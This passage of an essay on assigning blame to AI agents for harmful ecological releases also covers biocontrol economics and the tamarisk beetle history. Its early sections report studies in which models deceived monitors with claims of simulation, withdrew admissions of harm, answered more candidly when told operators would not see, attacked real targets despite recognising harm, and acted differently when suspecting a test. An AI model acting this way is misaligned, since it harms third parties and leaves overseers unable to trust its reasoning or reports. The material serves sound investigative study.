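The run was small and didn't produce a released model. Even at the end, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts. But if a developer trains a pest-control agent to avoid alarming language in its reasoning, the agent could recommend the same releases while writing less about the dangers. An investigator should check whether training affected what the agent wrote before concluding that it didn't foresee a danger it never mentioned.

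A model's reasoning can also be too persuasive. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claims about a simulation. A fluent explanation of why the native vine is safe could persuade a permitting official in the same way.

### What the agent answers when asked

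Investigators can stop a recorded run at any point and question the model. Anthropic did this at points throughout the Mythos 5 incident, asking whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the harmful software, almost none did, even though the evidence had grown stronger. Anyone who questioned it only then would have concluded that it had never suspected its actions might have real effects. Investigators should therefore question the fly agent using the record as it stood when the agent chose the fly.

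The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when told that the answer was a private note its operators would not see. When challenged after admitting possible harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and cut it to between 1% and 2%.

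The UK study found that six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

If an agent identifies a harm only when asked about it later, its answer is better evidence of negligence than of recklessness, because the question itself may have prompted the thought. Suppose someone asks the fly agent whether the larvae might eat the native vine, and it answers yes. The answer proves that the agent could have foreseen the harm, but not that it had foreseen it when it wrote the recommendation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something similar, that models' safety training may carry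 over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a tool detected signs that the model was representing them as real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weakly suggestive. An investigator shouldn't base a finding of recklessness on it.

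### Replaying the decision with one fact changed

A replay relies less on the agent's account of itself. The investigator restores the record to a point just before the decision, changes a fact, and runs the agent from there many times. If the agent acts differently when the fact is changed, the fact influenced its decision.

The UK researchers started from Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, at the point where it was about to submit the harmful code. They added statements suggesting or confirming that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. Anthropic ran similar replays of its own incident.

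| Replay | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Added 16 pieces of information showing that the target was real | Attacked in every sample |
| UK AISI | Added the same 16, plus a section telling it not to attack | Attacked in 3 of 25 samples |
| Anthropic | Added signs that the internet was real | Said it might be real much more often (88%, up from 11%), but took the harmful step about as often (roughly 45%) |
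| Anthropic | Added one plain statement that the server was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated one |
| Anthropic | Added a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before the next step | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Anthropic | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |

Mythos 5 needed an average of about four added pieces of information before it usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Further additions changed its answers but not its conduct. Of the evidence from 2026, this comes closest to showing a model that recognizes a risk and disregards it.

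The plain statement in Anthropic's replay did stop the original plan, which seems to conflict with the UK result. The incidents differed, so the comparison is rough, but the reminders suggest an explanation. Information had much more effect when it arrived just before an action than when the model worked for a few turns in between. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". An agent choosing an insect may read the crucial feeding record on the first day and write its recommendation hundreds of steps later. Showing it every known warning again just before it recommends anything would be an easy precaution.

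Investigators can also use replays to distinguish between agents whose conduct looks alike. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Its failure to check was serious, but its behaviour did depend on authorisation once the question came up. In the fly case, the investigator could add a line saying that larvae complete their development on the native vine. If the agent then asks for more tests, it had probably failed to appreciate the danger the first time, which points to negligence. If it repeats the warning accurately but still recommends the release, that supports a finding of recklessness.

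A replay shows what an agent tends to do, which may differ from what it did in the original run. One of Anthropic's unreleased research models stopped after noticing that it had broken into a real company's systems. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Investigators who saw only the original run would have thought the model much more careful than it was. If they had seen only the replays, they could just as easily have concluded that it carried on in the original run, so a finding about one recommendation needs support from the original record.

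Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. Opus 5.5 did not attack in the UK replays, but it also reasoned more about whether it was being evaluated. In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models were again far more likely to suspect a test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

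The larger test also shows why a harmless result proves little. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its written reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5's usually cited the harm or the limits of the task. Similarly, an agent that decides against using the fly because the import paperwork is slow should not be credited with protecting the native vine.

### Forecasts and what models can predict about ecosystems

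A dated forecast is the most useful record an agent can leave. "30% chance that this fly will breed on the native vine", written before the recommendation, shows that the agent had registered the risk and how large it thought the risk was. But a model will produce a number whenever someone asks for one, and its decisions may not depend on that number. Mythos 5's estimate dropped from 5% to less than half that with no new evidence, which shows that a single figure can reveal little about what an agent foresaw. The investigator should use the forecast made before anyone challenged the decision, and check whether the agent's plans changed when its forecasts did.

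A forecast also means little if the agent can't predict ecological outcomes. As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to test whether models can predict which native species a released organism will harm. A fair test would need recent or unpublished cases, because models' training data includes the published results of older releases.

The closest substitute is a game called Ecosphere. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on it and 19 other text games with hidden rules. In Ecosphere, the agent has a single budget for stocking a sealed habitat with plants, grazers, predators and microbes, and the habitat then runs for 30 simulated days. Overgrazed plants collapse, waste turns into toxic gas, and one newt can eat enough shrimp to let the snails survive. The agent gets five scored attempts and has to work out the rules from the results.

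The researchers checked the records of 11 agents, each a model paired with particular software, for evidence that the agent had discovered each rule. All 11 worked out the food web, the effect of predators and the danger from waste, but only two found the best stocking plan. An agent can evidently know every link in a food web without knowing what will happen when somebody adds an animal to it. The fly agent might likewise know that the larvae eat the imported vine's relatives, and that the native vine is one, but not connect the two facts. An investigator who finds both facts in its notes has good evidence of negligence, but needs some sign that the agent connected them before calling it reckless.

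The best agent in Ecosphere, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding software, averaged 80% of the maximum score on its best attempts but only 35% across all attempts. A release can be attempted only once, so the lower figure is more relevant. Agents did better in DreamGarden, a game about delayed ecological effects, but the longest delay was a few turns and they could restart ten times.

### Whether knowing about a harm changes what agents do

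*HarvestBench* tells the agent exactly what is in its way, so its awareness is not in doubt. A model directs tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually uses two of about 200 units of fuel. Nine models made 7,201 decisions. All of them avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, more than 98% of the time, so they understood the controls and chose to drive over every animal they killed.

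Kill rates ranged from 0.4% to 98.8% and depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When the instructions listed moral conduct among the scoring criteria, five of the six models that reason before answering had kill rates below 6%. Without that line, all six were above 84%. Adding four short points about how the tractor works raised one model's rate from 4% to 39%, even with the moral line still there, while filler text of the same length had no effect. The models had the same knowledge of the harm in every version. If the department's instructions mention only the imported vine and the deadline, the agent may know about the danger to the native vine and give it no weight.

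*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models good at completing tasks were not reliably good at knowing when to abstain. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office-style tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%.

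Some agents took an irreversible step and only then reported a problem. One cancelled a traveller's flight before finding that it couldn't book another. A warning at the end of an agent's report is therefore poor evidence of caution. If the fly agent submitted the permit application on Tuesday and noted on Wednesday that nobody had tested the native vine, the note shows that it knew by Wednesday, but the log of its actions is needed to establish what it knew and did before then.

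Agents are more likely to stop a task if they are told they can. In the incident that ended with the research model noticing a real company, the model's assigned target had shut down earlier, and the model had looked for another. When Anthropic replayed that moment with an instruction allowing the model to end a broken task without penalty, it abandoned the task every time. The department should state just as plainly in its request that "no suitable insect" is an acceptable answer.

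### How far these results carry over to ecology

The 2026 incidents came from exercises in which the task was to break into computers. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI deliberately ran its tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of task, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A department therefore can't use the attack rates to estimate how often an agent will recommend a dangerous insect.

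The models' main excuse will also be different, because a river forest is clearly real. An agent writing a proposal could instead assume that officials will check everything or that this is only a first draft. It is unknown whether agents rely on those assumptions as heavily as Mythos 5 relied on the excuse that it was in a simulation.

The methods used in these studies apply to ecological proposals better than the measured rates do. Showing the evidence to a fresh copy, asking at the moment of decision and changing one fact all work on any recorded task. A long literature review also gives an agent plenty of time to build up momentum. All three methods require the model version that made the proposal, with the same instructions and tools, because results differ so much between versions. The department should therefore secure continued access to that version before releasing anything.

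### A formula for the degree of blame

Suppose the investigator has settled what the agent believed. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), give a way to turn those beliefs into a number between 0 and 1. Blame for a harm depends on how much less likely the harm would have been if the agent had acted otherwise, discounted by what the alternative would have cost:

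blame for *a* compared with *b* = max(0, P(harm if *a*) − P(harm if *b*)) × (N − extra cost of *b*) / N

Here *a* is what the agent did and *b* is an alternative. The extra cost counts as zero if *b* cost less than *a*. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's cost reduces the blame for not choosing it. The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest value the formula gives for any available alternative. The formula does not depend on whether the harm happened.

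In this invented example, the agent recommended releasing the fly at once and believed that doing so had a 30% chance of destroying the native vine. N is $2 million.

| Alternative | Believed chance of losing the native vine | Extra cost | Blame compared with this alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first, and release only if the fly passes | 3% | $0.4 million | 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.216 |
| Clear the imported vine by hand | 1% | $1.5 million | 0.29 × 0.25 = 0.073 |

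The agent's degree of blame is 0.216, because it could have tested first. Clearing by hand was slightly safer than testing, but its cost largely excuses the agent for not choosing it. If N were $20 million, the agent's degree of blame would be about 0.265 for not testing and 0.268 for not clearing by hand, making the latter the stronger complaint. The formula doesn't determine N, so whoever is judging has to decide how much money it is worth spending to protect the native vine.

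A problem with the formula is that an agent can get less blame for the same release if it does less research. Suppose the agent never looked up the fly's other hosts, and so believed that the chance of losing the native vine was 2% with an immediate release and 1% with a test first. Its degree of blame compared with testing would then be 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, one twenty-seventh of the earlier figure.

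One fix is to repeat the calculation with the probabilities that a competent search would have produced. If those were 30% and 3%, the figure returns to 0.216. Comparing the two results also distinguishes grades of fault. A high figure from the agent's own probabilities suggests recklessness. If that figure is low but the one based on a competent search is high, this suggests negligence. If both are low, this suggests an honest mistake.

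The other repair is to apply the formula to the agent's earlier decision not to check, which is where any blame for culpable ignorance begins. Suppose that when the agent skipped the check, it believed that an unchecked fly had an 8% chance of destroying some native plant, that checking would cut this to 1%, and that checking would take minutes. Its degree of blame for skipping the check is then about 0.07, nearly nine times the figure for the recommendation. This calculation uses only beliefs the agent actually held.

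## Deciding whether the remaining risk was worth taking

An agent that knew of a risk was reckless only if taking that risk was also unjustifiable. A surgeon who performs an operation knowing that it will probably kill the patient is not reckless if the patient consents and would certainly die without it. Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, the judge considers the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the actor. For a release, that means comparing the risk that remained after the agent's inquiry with the likely benefit and with the department's other options.

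### The Hand formula

The best-known way to make this comparison comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore, and with someone aboard, nearby tugs could have kept it afloat. To decide whether the owner was careless to leave the barge unattended, Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

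B < P × L

Tugs were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour, so Hand held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk completely. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a teaching guide, therefore measures a precaution's benefit by how much it reduces the expected cost of accidents.

Suppose an imported weed is overrunning an island's pastures, and an agent proposes releasing a sap-sucking insect against it. All amounts in this invented example are in units of $100,000. If the insect is safe, the release is worth 40. If it is harmful, it will wipe out a native shrub, for a net loss of 1,000. A host-range test on the shrub costs 2, catches 90% of harmful insects and never rejects a safe one. If the insect has a 5% chance of being harmful, the expected values are:

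- **Release untested:** 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −12
- **Test first:** 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 2 = 31

Leaving the weed alone has a value of 0. Testing is the best option because only one harmful insect in ten passes the test. In Hand's terms, the burden of testing is 2 and it removes an expected loss of 45, so skipping it is negligent.

| Chance of harm | Leave the weed | Release untested | Test first |
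|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −12 | 31 |
| 0.4% | 0 | 35.8 | 37.4 |

The second row uses the share of past weed-control species that reviewers judged able to harm whole plant populations. At that rate, releasing the insect without the test is much better than leaving the weed, but testing first is better still. An agent that skipped the test would therefore have taken a risk that wasn't worth taking, even though the release was worth its risk overall.

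The *Model Penal Code* requires a gross deviation from proper conduct, so the size of the gap matters too. At 5%, the test reduces expected losses by more than 22 times its cost, so an agent that knew this and skipped the test was reckless. At 0.4%, it reduces them by less than twice its cost. Skipping it then might be careless in the civil sense, but would hardly be a gross deviation. However, an estimate as low as 0.4% would seldom be justified for an untested insect.

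### What the formula leaves out

An extinct shrub can't be replaced the way a sunken barge can, so the 1,000 in the example is a judgement about what the shrub is worth. An agent should show how much the decision depends on that judgement. At a 5% chance of harm, testing first is better than leaving the weed unless the loss exceeds 7,200, or $720 million. Officials can then argue about whether losing the shrub would be worse than that, which they couldn't do if the agent hid the value in a spreadsheet.

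The formula also uses average losses. Markovits, in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, points out that precautions change the spread of possible losses as well as the average. Preventing a certain loss of 10 and preventing a 1% chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected value, but it would be reasonable to spend more to prevent the larger loss if an island could not recover from it.

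The gains and losses also fall on different people. Ranchers may get most of the 40, while the loss falls on people who harvest the shrub. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* questions why negligence law should add up everyone's burdens and losses and compare the totals when there are other ways to compare interests. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, objects to how the formula treats risks that one person imposes on another. On the island, the test still leaves an expected loss of 5, and other people bear it however careful the ranchers are. That is a good reason to ask the shrub harvesters before the release, and perhaps to compensate them afterwards, but it doesn't make the decision careless.

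### What waiting is worth

Used carelessly, the formula also treats the release as a choice between now and never. The department could wait and release the insect next year, but it can't take the insect back once it has released it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this difference has a value of its own.

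Henry's example was a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who leaves the forests standing can still build the road after learning more about what they are worth, but one who builds first can no longer use that knowledge. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

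Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision cannot be undone and there is an opportunity to learn more.

If the insect had a 5% chance of causing harm on the island and the department could learn nothing more about it, the best choice would be to leave the weed, for a value of 0. Being able to wait for a test result raises that value to 33 before the cost of the test, so the quasi-option value is 33, while the test costs only 2. If the chance of harm were 0.4%, the quasi-option value would fall to 3.6, because the department would probably release the insect whatever it learned.

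Suppose the weed does another 3 units of damage while the test runs. At a 5% risk, testing first is still worth 28. At 0.4%, it is worth 34.4, slightly less than the 35.8 from releasing at once. An agent that skipped the test for this reason would have a good defence if its estimates of the risk and the delay were sound.

This case also shows why quasi-option value can differ from the value of the information in the decision as a whole. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) examines this distinction. The test result is worth 3.6 to a department that was going to wait anyway, but a free result would be worth only 0.6 to one that would otherwise have released the insect immediately, because that department would have to accept the 3 units of damage to get it.

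Quasi-option value doesn't justify waiting forever. A department that shelves the proposal for ten years and runs no tests learns nothing and lets the weed spread. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy would generally involve "some restriction of the activity", which is much less than a ban. An investigator should ask what the agent could have learned by waiting, how soon, and what losses the delay would have caused. In Queensland in 1935, one summer would have shown whether toads could reach the beetles.

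### Precaution and the cost of doing nothing

Environmental policy has its own rule for uncertain dangers, the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. An agent following this version can't dismiss a report of larvae on a native plant merely because it is unconfirmed. Stronger versions require the people proposing an activity to show that it is safe. If that meant proving safety with certainty, no weed-control insect could qualify, because even good tests miss some harmful insects.

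Critics complain that the precautionary principle is vague about how much evidence should trigger it and how much precaution should follow. A more serious problem is that precautions can also cause harm. Leaving an imported vine to smother a river forest may be as irreversible as releasing the wrong fly, so a strict version of the principle would forbid both. Perry (2024) finds a similar gap in the Hand formula, which includes the burden on the person who takes a precaution but omits the harm it does to others. On the island, the burden of the test should include the extra season of damage to the ranchers' pastures.

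This argument is strongest for gene drives against malaria. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the disease caused 610,000 deaths and 282 million cases in 2024, roughly nine million more cases than the year before (*New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year*, 2025). About 95% of the deaths were in WHO's African region, mostly among children under five. WHO's Kenya office was still citing the 2024 estimates in October 2026, when it warned that Africa was off track to meet its malaria targets (allAfrica, *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals*, 2026).

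If a gene drive could prevent one in ten of Africa's malaria deaths, each year of unnecessary delay would lead to about 58,000 deaths that it could have prevented. An agent that recommended five more years of tests that were unlikely to change the decision could be making a worse mistake than one that recommended a release.

A high death toll from malaria does not show that a particular gene drive would reduce it. The drive might fail, or mosquitoes might evolve resistance to it. A fair comparison would include both doing nothing and spending more on newer tools, including better nets and vaccines, while the tests continue. WHO estimates that these tools helped prevent a million deaths in 2024, when malaria programmes received $3.9 billion of the $9.3 billion target.

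Fredros Okumu, who studies malaria mosquitoes, argues in Think Global Health that African countries should test gene drives themselves instead of dismissing them because of "speculative rumors". His argument supports starting the tests sooner, but not skipping them. The argument that inaction does harm is also much weaker for the fly, because the imported vine doesn't kill people. It would matter only if the vine were destroying the forest so fast that waiting one more season made a real difference.

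### If the loss has no ceiling or nobody knows the odds

Suppose nobody can say how bad the island's loss might be, because pollinators and birds depend on the shrub. If the possible loss is unlimited, any chance of it makes the expected harm of the release infinite. Testing doesn't change this, because it misses some harmful insects. But leaving the weed might also carry a tiny chance of an unlimited loss. Every option would then have infinite expected harm, so the department couldn't use expected harm to rank them. It could instead compare how likely each option is to cause the worst outcome, and accept a higher chance only for a very good reason.

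Real losses on an island are finite but can be enormous. In the table below, the loss is 1,000,000 and the chance of harm is 0.4%. Each test costs 2 and independently catches 90% of the harmful insects that reach it.

| Tests before release | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | −3,960 |
| One | −362 |
| Two | −4 |
| Three | 30 |

A single test that would be plenty for a loss of 1,000 is far from enough here. The improvement in each row depends on the tests failing for different reasons, so repeating one flawed trial three times wouldn't help.

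An unknown probability is often less of an obstacle than it sounds. With the original loss of 1,000 and no cost of delay, the best choice changes at only two points:

| Chance of harm | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.22% | Release untested |
| 0.22% to 27% | Test first |
| Above 27% | Leave the weed |

An agent that can only narrow the chance to between 1% and 20% already knows enough to recommend a test, so its uncertainty doesn't excuse skipping one. An investigator should also look for estimates that are conveniently low and more precise than the evidence supports. If the evidence fits anything from 0.1% to 5% and the agent reports 0.2%, it has chosen a figure from the small part of the range where the test looks unnecessary.

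Sometimes nobody can give even a rough range for the chance of disaster, as with the first release of an entirely new kind of organism. One cautious rule is to ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. On the island, that means never releasing anything, since the worst outcome is 0 for leaving the weed, −1,000 for an untested release and −1,002 for a tested one. The choice is the same whether the chance of disaster is one in three or one in a billion, and the rule would have blocked nearly every successful weed-control programme. The rule makes more sense as a reason to look for smaller, reversible steps that would provide evidence about the odds.

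The law may not require anyone to estimate the odds of harm. The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) defines risk as the probability of an effect on something specific that people want to protect, and notes that studies under the US National Environmental Policy Act don't have to include these probabilities. A file about the fly might therefore meet the legal requirements without giving any probabilities, and the investigator would have to work out what range a competent assessor would have given.

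### From the laboratory to open release

Phased testing lets researchers learn about a risk by taking a little of it at a time. They begin in a setting where they can destroy every organism, and move to a more exposed one only if the results meet criteria they set beforehand. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) and the National Academies both adapt a testing sequence that WHO published for modified mosquitoes.

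| Step | What researchers can learn | How they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Whether the change works and stays stable over generations | Destroy the colony |
| Large cage | How the insects mate and behave in more natural conditions | Destroy the caged insects and trap any that escape |
| Isolated site, such as an island | How they spread in the wild and affect other species | Remove every carrier before one leaves |
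| Open release | Whether disease falls across a region | For a self-spreading drive, perhaps not at all |

Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The National Academies' illustrative criteria include cutting the target population by more than 60% and interbreeding with neighbouring species less than 1% of the time over ten generations. If an agent sets the interbreeding limit at 1%, measures 3%, and then raises the limit to 5% without new evidence, the change counts against the agent.

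The early steps work about as well for gene-drive insects as for other insects. The later steps work much less well, because a few gene-drive mosquitoes could reach the mainland by boat and start spreading the drive there. An island trial may therefore turn out to be a small open release that nobody can end. The National Academies warn that a gene drive's ability to spread makes confinement "much more difficult (or even irrelevant)".

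James and colleagues therefore treat field testing as a series of expanding releases with no sharp boundaries between phases. They put the main safety decision at the end of confined testing, before any mosquitoes are released, as biologists do when they use natural enemies to control pests. They also recommend that independent experts assess the risks, that the results be made public, and that researchers update the assessment before each step.

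Whether an agent is at fault depends partly on which questions it leaves for the field trial. It can reasonably leave some if it proposes a sterile insect. But if it proposes a gene drive or a fertile fly, it can't leave a serious question, such as whether the larvae eat a native relative, because the trial itself might cause the harm. The fly has to be tested for that in quarantine.

Some questions about a gene drive can't be answered by indoor testing. The National Academies acknowledge that gaps in ecological knowledge are hard to quantify without field data, and collecting those data for a drive means accepting some of the risk. One partial solution is to first release mosquitoes that carry the same modification without the drive, which provides field data without a permanent change because the modification fades from the population. But James and colleagues caution that these mosquitoes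 would affect the environment less widely and for less time, so testing them can't reveal everything the drive would do. The extra testing could also delay the real product considerably.

Another idea is a reversal drive, a second gene drive that overwrites the first. When the National Academies reviewed it in 2016, researchers had shown it only in the laboratory. It would also leave the molecular cutter in the animals' DNA. Even a perfect reversal would not bring back predators that had starved in the meantime. If an agent's file relies on a reversal drive to make a release safe, the investigator should look for evidence that the drive works in that species and faster than the harm would develop.

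### The same harm with four different files

Suppose the island releases the insect and the shrub disappears, causing a loss of 1,000. Before any testing, a competent assessor would have put the chance of this at 5%. The finding depends on what was in the file at the time of the recommendation.

| What the file contains | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tests in which the insect ignored the shrub | Honest mistake | The clean result cut the chance of harm to about 0.5%, and the release was then worth about 35 |
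| Tests on other plants but not on the shrub, a close relative of the weed | Negligence | A test costing 2 would have removed an expected loss of 45 |
| A report of the insect breeding on the shrub, which the agent read and left out of its proposal | Recklessness | The agent had registered a risk that the benefit couldn't justify, and officials had no chance to consider it |
| Sound tests, and no sign of a virus in the insect that science could not yet detect and that killed the shrub | Honest mistake | No inquiry possible at the time would have found the virus |

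After clean tests, the insect still carries a 0.5% risk of disaster. A department that released 190 such insects should expect about one disaster, with nobody at fault. That finding of no fault depends on the quality of the test, and it could change to negligence if the agent tested the shrub only with the weed present.

Leaving a close relative untested was negligent only if the agent never noticed the gap. If it noticed and dropped the test to save 2 units, it was reckless, because it knowingly accepted an expected loss many times larger than the saving.

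Suppose the agent left out a report that raised the chance of harm to 30%. An untested release would then be worth −272, and even a release after a clean test would be worth slightly less than zero. Even if the agent had an honest reason to distrust the report, such as evidence that its author had misidentified the plant, it should have included the report and explained the problem, which would have taken a paragraph. If the file shows that the agent sincerely rejected the warning after a careless check, negligence is the better finding. If the agent gave no reason and described the shrub as safe in its proposal, a finding of recklessness is hard to avoid.

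The excuse that a mechanism was unknown to science covers only what nobody could have found, not everything the agent didn't know. The agent also had to take ordinary precautions against dangers nobody had identified. If it skipped the usual period of breeding the insects in quarantine, and shrubs kept alongside them would have visibly sickened, then the agent was negligent, because it could have discovered the harm without being able to identify the virus.

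## Judging conduct after release: the tamarisk beetle

An agent that recommends a release for good reasons can still be at fault for what it does in the years after it. Its forecast rests on assumptions about how the organism will behave, and these can stop being true as the organism spreads. That happened with a leaf beetle that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) released against tamarisk, a Eurasian tree that lines rivers across the American West.

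The beetle looked like a good choice. Tamarisk's family has no native species in North America. In tests, the larvae developed readily on tamarisk, rarely on shrubs of one related genus, and on no other plant tested. The potential benefit was large, since tamarisk covers at least 360,000 hectares and removing it by other means costs millions of dollars per project, according to *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles (Diorhabda spp.)*.

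The danger was that successful control of tamarisk would destroy nesting habitat for the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small songbird. The bird had lost much of its willow habitat to dams, farming and grazing, and many pairs nested in tamarisk instead. The government listed it as endangered in February 1995, four months before USDA had planned to start releasing beetles. Beetles can strip the leaves from a whole stand of tamarisk in the nesting season, which leaves eggs and chicks without shade or cover.

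### A safeguard based on day length

The beetles that USDA released into the open in 2001 came from north-western China and Kazakhstan. They stop breeding and go dormant when the days become short enough. Bean, Dudley and Keller (2007), in *Seasonal Timing of Diapause Induction Limits the Effective Range of Diorhabda elongata*, measured the critical day length, at which half the beetles go dormant. It was between 14 hours 50 minutes and 15 hours 8 minutes in the laboratory, depending on temperature, and about 14 hours 39 minutes in the field.

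South of 36°20′ N, even the longest day of the year is shorter than 14 hours 39 minutes, so beetles there would produce one generation, go dormant in midsummer and have to survive until spring. A little further north, they would have only a brief breeding season. Bean and colleagues predicted that early dormancy would kill more beetles south of the 38th parallel, where they had so far failed to establish. USDA put the northern limit of the flycatcher's range at about the 37th parallel, so the beetles seemed unlikely to do much damage where the birds nested.

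Officials were already relying on this reasoning in 2005, when USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) approved a programme to raise beetles at nursery sites in 13 states. Laboratory and field evidence supported the forecast, but the forecast described the beetles that USDA had imported. The northern beetle can produce two generations a year, so after seven years the beetles in the field could be 14 generations removed from the imported ones.

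### How the beetles reached the birds

McLeod (2018) reconstructs the history in *Unintended consequences*, largely from the agencies' own documents. She has surveyed flycatchers on these rivers and is critical of the programme. She reports that in 2004 a county weed department in Utah collected beetles from a federal test site at Delta and released them near Moab. In 2006, the city of St. George released beetles on the Virgin River, just above the 37th parallel and close to nesting flycatchers. Widespread defoliation began there in August 2008. By the end of 2013, the beetles had reached about 35° N, 150 miles away in a straight line.

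The beetles were also evolving. Bean, Dalin and Dudley (2012), in *Evolution of critical day length for diapause induction enables range expansion*, sampled four North American sites seven years after the introduction. The critical day length for diapause had fallen, most of all in the south. At one site, the change was associated with 16 extra days of breeding. The researchers saw this as good news for tamarisk control, and UC Santa Barbara's *Tamarisk Biocontrol Efforts Get Evolutionary Boost* quotes Dudley calling it "one of the clearest cases of rapid evolution".

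St. George lies north of 36°20′, so even the original beetles could have bred there briefly each summer. The city's release therefore probably explains the early damage there better than evolution does. Evolution helps explain why the beetles kept thriving farther south.

### What people could have foreseen

In 1998, the team of scientists advising on the flycatcher's recovery warned the US Fish and Wildlife Service that people might carry the beetles out of the release areas. The programme's partners agreed in 1999 not to redistribute the beetles without a USDA permit, according to *Center for Biological Diversity et al v. Vilsack et al*, a 2017 ruling on the programme by the US District Court for the District of Nevada. By 2005, any forecast that depended on people leaving the beetles alone was out of date, because beetles had already spread within Utah with human help. USDA knew this and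 left the state out of the new programme for that reason.

Whether the evolution was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Biologists knew that the day-length response could change. *Local adaptation to seasonal cues at the fronts* explains that in many insects, northern populations have a longer critical day length than southern ones of the same species. This pattern could hardly have arisen unless the response evolved. By 2003, William Bradshaw, Christina Holzapfel and colleagues had published evidence that the pitcher-plant mosquito's response had shifted within years as the climate warmed.

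USDA conceded in its 2005 environmental assessment that the beetles could eventually adapt to the south, but argued that this would take a long time because the beetles had spread only 1.5 miles in three years. That was a poor argument, since how fast beetles spread is weak evidence of how fast they evolve. The assessment also recorded a spread of 50 miles in four years.

Nobody could have confidently predicted how fast the beetle would evolve. Later research on another insect, the brown marmorated stink bug, shows how much the speed of evolution can vary. *The Invasive Caucasian Populations of the Brown Marmorated Stink Bug Halyomorpha halys* concludes that the bugs in the Caucasus had probably adapted to local conditions within a few years. *Flying over Eurasia* found that evolution in three other invasive populations may have been "too slow to keep up" with the bug's spread.

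Expecting the beetles to take longer than seven years to adapt was therefore an honest mistake. But approving the programme without arranging to retest the beetles' response to day length looks negligent, because USDA had accepted that the response could change and researchers knew how to measure it.

The forecasts of how fast the beetles would travel are harder to defend.

| Where the figure appeared | Expected spread |
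|---|---|
| USDA's draft assessment, 1997 | 2–4 miles a year |
| USDA's revised proposal, 1998 | Up to 20 miles a year |
| Fish and Wildlife Service's approval, June 1999 | Tens of feet a year |
| USDA's environmental assessment, July 1999 | Tens of metres a year at most, judging by related beetles |
| **Actual spread from St. George, 2006–2013** | **Slightly over 20 miles a year** |

USDA's highest estimate, 20 miles a year, was almost exactly right, but McLeod found no acknowledgement in the 1998 proposal that the figure had changed. The Fish and Wildlife Service then approved the releases after USDA staff told it that the beetles would barely move. Officials who had the higher estimate and relied on one of tens of feet, without explaining the difference, were at least negligent. Finding them reckless would require evidence that someone still believed the higher figure.

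### When the forecast stopped being an excuse

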